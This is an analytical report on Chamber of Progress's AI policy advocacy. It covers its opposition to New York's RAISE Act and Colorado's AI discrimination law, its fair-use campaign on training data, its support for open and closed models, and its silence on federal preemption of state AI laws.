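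The group also complained that the bill penalized research by tying fines to a company's spending on computing and its number of staff. The bill that both houses passed instead capped fines at $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones, and $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. This removed the objection, at least for computing costs. The change did not obviously help small developers, since a fine that rises with computing costs is lower for a company that spends less.

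The signatories greatly overstated developers' liability under the bill, comparing it to holding a carmaker responsible for "every accident on the road." The $10 million and $30 million fines were for a developer's own breaches of the act, and a third party's misuse of a model would not have been a breach in itself. The ban on unreasonably risky releases did require developers to consider misuse before release, but the word "unreasonable" already excluded the unforeseeable cases that worried the signatories. They also suggested that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but neither the California staff's comparisons nor press accounts of the bill mention such a requirement.

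The letter described New York's 2,000 AI start-ups as the companies at risk and gave drug discovery and personalized teaching as examples of their work. Most of these start-ups would have had no duties under the bill, which applied to large developers. As with SB 1047, the argument is stronger when it is about indirect effects on start-ups that build on larger companies' models.

The signatories had a stronger argument about the bill's reach. They warned that New York would become "a de facto national regulator," and any large state that regulates frontier models has some of that effect. Wiener said at the SB 53 hearing that his bill covered companies doing business in California and that, as far as he knew, all the large developers did business there.

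They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing center for universities, if AI models were so dangerous. The exemption was hard to justify, since a dangerous model would be no safer for having come from a university. But it was not an admission that the danger was exaggerated, as they took it to be. One of SB 53's sponsors described Empire AI's 200 or so researchers as working on climate models and cancer diagnosis. Legislators may have thought that these researchers would never train a frontier model.

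Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul took it up in December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, she replaced the original text with wording almost identical to SB 53. Her draft dropped the duty to keep risks reasonably low, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and a requirement to report security incidents. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to follow California more closely.

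Hochul signed the act later that month after further talks with legislators. The agreed version kept incident reporting, with a 72-hour deadline, and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Within three months, a California law that Chamber of Progress had wanted Newsom to veto had become the industry's preferred model for New York. The group had asked for no law at all, but the final one lacked the provisions furthest from the group's own approach.

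### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205 is a better test of the misuse approach in practice because it mainly concerns how people use AI. It requires both developers and the organizations that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. In its March 2024 letter on SB 1047, Chamber of Progress had complained that the California bill did not address "problematic users, or even problematic applications." Two months later, the group also asked for a veto of Colorado's bill, which did address applications.

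Kouri Marshall, who handled the group's state policy in the central region, wrote to Governor Jared Polis on 10 May 2024. In the letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that disclosure duties would discourage smaller platforms and force companies to reveal business secrets on their websites, including the data used to train their systems. The law requires less disclosure than that. Developers have to give their business customers high-level summaries of the training data and publish a general statement about their systems and how they manage the risks, and they can withhold trade secrets.

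Marshall proposed strengthening Colorado's existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay so that the same rules would apply online and offline, a more concrete alternative than the group offered on SB 53. He argued that people can't always tell whether bias came from the data, the model or the person who approved the decision. That is a good reason not to blame the developer automatically, but it is also a problem for his alternative, because someone refused a loan would have the same difficulty proving a case under the older laws. Requiring systems to be tested and the results documented is one way to produce the missing evidence.

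Polis signed the bill a week later but said that he had reservations, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. The group then took its case to the state task force that was reviewing the law. In those comments, Chamber of Progress (2025) told the task force that legislators had "lost an opportunity to police harm" by regulating technology. It warned against covering more companies and asked for a delay and for rules specific to each sector. (The printed date, 17 December 2025, is a mistake. The letter was online before then, and the task force finished its report in early 2025, so the group most likely wrote it in December 2024.)

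The two letters show that the group wants the law to apply when someone causes harm, preferably through existing statutes. Although it prefers rules on use to rules on development, it objects to preventive duties even on companies that use AI to make decisions about people. This position is consistent, but narrower than the group's criticism of SB 1047 suggested.

Colorado's legislators granted a delay in August 2025, moving the law's start from February to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026. According to Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, the US Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the order is weak evidence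 of whether the law was unconstitutional.

Legislators also advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one, and in June 2026 Jung expected Polis to sign it. Chamber of Progress had asked for both a delay and a narrower law, but so had many Colorado businesses, and the governor had wanted changes from the start. The lawsuit that stopped enforcement was brought by a company that does not appear on any published list of the group's partners.

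## What does it want instead, in federal law and on open models?

Chamber of Progress wants narrow rules aimed at particular harms and more public spending on computing power. It also wants courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without a license, and the law to allow open-weight models alongside closed ones. It has no known public position on the main 2025 and 2026 proposals to override state AI laws.

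### Targeted rules and public computing

Chamber of Progress (2024) set out much of this program in a letter dated 12 July 2024 to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had held a workshop on competition in AI. The group asked regulators to judge a new AI system by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. If the added danger is small, the group wants regulators to target that danger rather than regulate broadly.

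Its example was "information integrity," roughly the problem of AI-generated misinformation. The group doubted that governments should make formal policy on this. It thought voluntary action by social media platforms and fact-checking by the media were "likely preferable," and it suggested transparency and better ways of verifying content. Its misuse approach involved little or no new law on misinformation, whereas in Colorado it had proposed strengthening existing anti-discrimination laws.

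The letter opposed "excessive licensing requirements, rigorous mandatory compliance audits, or high financial penalties" for model developers, arguing that they would keep smaller firms out of the market. Its evidence was thin. To show that civil penalties scare investors away from AI start-ups, the group cited a 2019 report on how legal protections for online platforms attract venture capital. Investors dislike legal risk in both cases, but liability for users' posts is different from a fine for ignoring safety rules.

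The group also used the EU's AI Act as a warning. It cited fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but that maximum is for banned practices such as social scoring, and the limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. It also pointed to Apple's decision to withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of AI safety rules.

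The letter was more concrete about public investment. It called computing power the biggest bottleneck in the AI supply chain and asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would fund and make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing for researchers. It also asked for faster permits and environmental reviews for chip factories receiving federal subsidies. Two months earlier, Chamber of Progress had praised a Senate roadmap on AI from Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, partly because it backed NAIRR. The group's praise for CalCompute in California is consistent with its support for NAIRR.

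These proposals would help university researchers and bring business to backers that sell chips or rent out computing power, such as Nvidia and Amazon. They are a weaker answer to the Antitrust Division's question. The letter quoted Senator Klobuchar's warning against "turning a blind eye to exclusionary conduct" and responded with ways to produce more chips and computing power. A larger supply lowers prices, but it doesn't stop a dominant cloud company from giving its own models better terms than a rival's.

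### Training on copyrighted work

The group has campaigned harder on copyright than on most of this program. Developers train generative models partly on large quantities of existing writing, photos and other works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025). This normally involves copying them. Whether a developer needs permission depends on fair use, which US courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

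In mid-2024 the group launched a campaign called Generate & Create to defend fair use "in the courts and in legislatures around the country." The campaign's first principle is that training on publicly available information is generally fair use. The group also favors copyright registration for AI-assisted works with "meaningful human involvement," opposes copyright in styles or ideas, and argues that AI tools for making art should not belong only to major studios and labels. Its staff made the campaign's mascot, Arty Fish, with Midjourney and the campaign's song with Suno. Both companies were partners of the group by October 2025.

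That fall more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against the unlicensed use of their work for training. Adam Eisgrau, who runs the group's copyright policy, replied in Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that a licensing regime would "seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law." His point about competition is reasonable, because a licensing rule could protect incumbents like Google, which can afford to license a large archive when a new company may not be able to. But free training material also saves Google a lot of money.

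By contrast, Pedigo (2025), in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, wrote for Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, that declaring training fair use would devalue publishers' content and erode their chances to license it. The two sides disagree partly about whether lost license fees should count as market harm. Counting them risks circular reasoning, since publishers can only lose fees that the law entitles them to charge. But some AI companies have paid for licenses voluntarily, so a licensing market does exist.

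In August 2026, the group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, filed a court brief on a second kind of market harm, competition from new works made with AI. The case was a lawsuit by authors against the AI company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) argued that copyright exists "to inhibit infringement, not creative competition," and that judges should not let "speculative competitive harms" decide the question of fair use. On this view, a new romance novel written with AI competes with existing ones just as another novelist's book would, and copyright doesn't protect anyone from that competition.

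The difficulty is scale, because no human novelist can read millions of books and then produce thousands of new ones in a day. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this in June 2025. William Alsup, ruling in a case against Anthropic, compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write and rejected the claim that the resulting competition was a copyright harm. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered too little evidence, but he wrote that AI output flooding the market could defeat a fair-use defense in many other cases. Both rulings supported the group's conclusion about training, but only Alsup's accepted this part of its reasoning.

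The Electronic Frontier Foundation's involvement is evidence that people outside the industry sincerely hold this view of fair use. It doesn't support everything the group has said on the subject. In the letter to the White House science adviser that Dayen reported, the group put AI companies' possible liability at up to $1.5 trillion. The legal maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, so reaching that total would take ten million works, all at the maximum. When Anthropic settled claims over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay about $3,000 per work. At that rate ten million works would cost $30 billion, which is a very large sum but 50 times smaller. (The settlement covered pirated copies and not training as such, so it is only a rough guide.)

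### Open and closed models

In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on powerful models whose weights (their trained parameters) are widely available. Chamber of Progress lists its 27 March comment under the title "Allow for Both Open and Closed AI Models." It explained its reasoning in a letter to the Justice Department that July, saying that an abundance of both kinds of model is "vital for maintaining competition" and that open models give researchers and start-ups a base to build on.

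The first argument for open models is that a start-up can download a capable one instead of paying to train its own or depending on a supplier that could raise prices or cut it off. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that an organization can use a cheap open model for routine work and reserve frontier models for problems that need them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, since it funds Chamber of Progress and sells chips to people who run either kind of model, but the savings are real.

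The case against open weights is that a release is permanent. If a company finds that its closed model helps people build weapons, it can change or withdraw the model, or block the users responsible. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with copies that others hold. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and Brookings reported during the debate on SB 1047 that the cost of doing so is trivial.

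Supporters often compare open weights to open-source software, whose users find and fix its flaws. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) told the same inquiry that open-weight models bring only some of those benefits. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can check a model's billions of weights that way. He also expected that rising costs and secrecy might leave open models further behind the best closed ones. By late 2026 the lag was still only a few months, so the benefits and dangers of frontier models reach the public quickly.

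Chamber of Progress answers the danger with its marginal-risk test. Its July letter endorsed Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang's point that much of the harmful content AI can produce is already on the internet. The test is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each increase is small, but after the tenth the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, which the letter did not propose.

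On 30 July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them for now. This was close to what the group had asked for, though NTIA had received 332 comments and nothing shows that the group's was decisive. Supporting "both open and closed" models let the group avoid choosing between its backers Meta, which was giving its Llama models away, and Google, which kept its most capable models closed.

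### The federal attempts to override state laws

Congress first came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the Senate version would have denied states that did not comply access to $500 million in new broadband funds, and any state that took some of that money would have put its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program at risk.

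Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the provision, revised it to let states keep "tech-neutral" laws that also affect AI, such as general consumer protection, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the idea, though the vote was on a version that would have stopped states from acting but set no federal rules instead.

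Republicans tried again that fall with the annual defense bill. When this also failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. At the signing, he said AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one works indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband money. The department's decision in April 2026 to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law fits that strategy.

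Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House sent Congress a framework on 20 March 2026 asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft known as the Great American AI Act, which would pause state laws about AI development for three years and place new federal duties on large developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

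The draft was narrower than the moratorium. It would have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, but probably not the parts of Colorado's law that apply to companies using AI to make decisions about people.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced that the federal rules would instead become a national minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more strongly, so companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states such as California.

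Chamber of Progress has no known public statement on the moratorium, the executive order, the White House framework or the June draft. The views of its funders and allies don't establish its own. Obsolete named Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, both of which have funded the group, as the most aggressive supporters of the moratorium, but the group maintains that funders do not set its positions. The R Street Institute, which had joined the group's letters against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, asked Congress for temporary preemption in January 2026 in its *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

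The group comes closest to a position in the RAISE Act letter, where it complains that New York would become "a de facto national regulator." Someone who holds that view could equally want Congress to override state laws or New York to pass a weaker one. Supporting the June draft would also have meant accepting federal duties on developers in return for relief from state laws, and the group had spent two years opposing that kind of rule in the states.

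### A divided audience

Preemption is an awkward subject for an association that mainly addresses Democrats. None of the party's senators voted to keep the moratorium, and in November 2025 the Center for American Progress, one of the most influential think tanks on the Democratic side, set out the case against another attempt in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption ...*. Trahan, by contrast, was willing to include a three-year preemption in a bill that also regulated developers, before she switched to a federal floor. Democrats therefore disagree more about what states should give up in exchange for a federal law than about whether to regulate AI.

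The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections made that disagreement more important. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that they planned to legislate on both AI systems and data centers. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026), Haven warned that the industry would use its resources to "draw Democrats back into the fold." Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that favors stronger regulation, and she was writing about the industry as a whole.

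Within two days of the election, Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The group's emphasis had changed markedly since 2024, when it told California that the dangers had "no basis in reality." Technology executives were already asking for regulation in September, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported.

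How much the group has moved depends on the kind of standards it would accept. Voluntary standards would fit its earlier program, and so might mandatory ones for companies that use AI in sensitive decisions. Binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models would be a reversal. The group's positions on the September 2026 voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, and on the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, would help show how far it has moved, but it is unclear whether it has taken a position on either.
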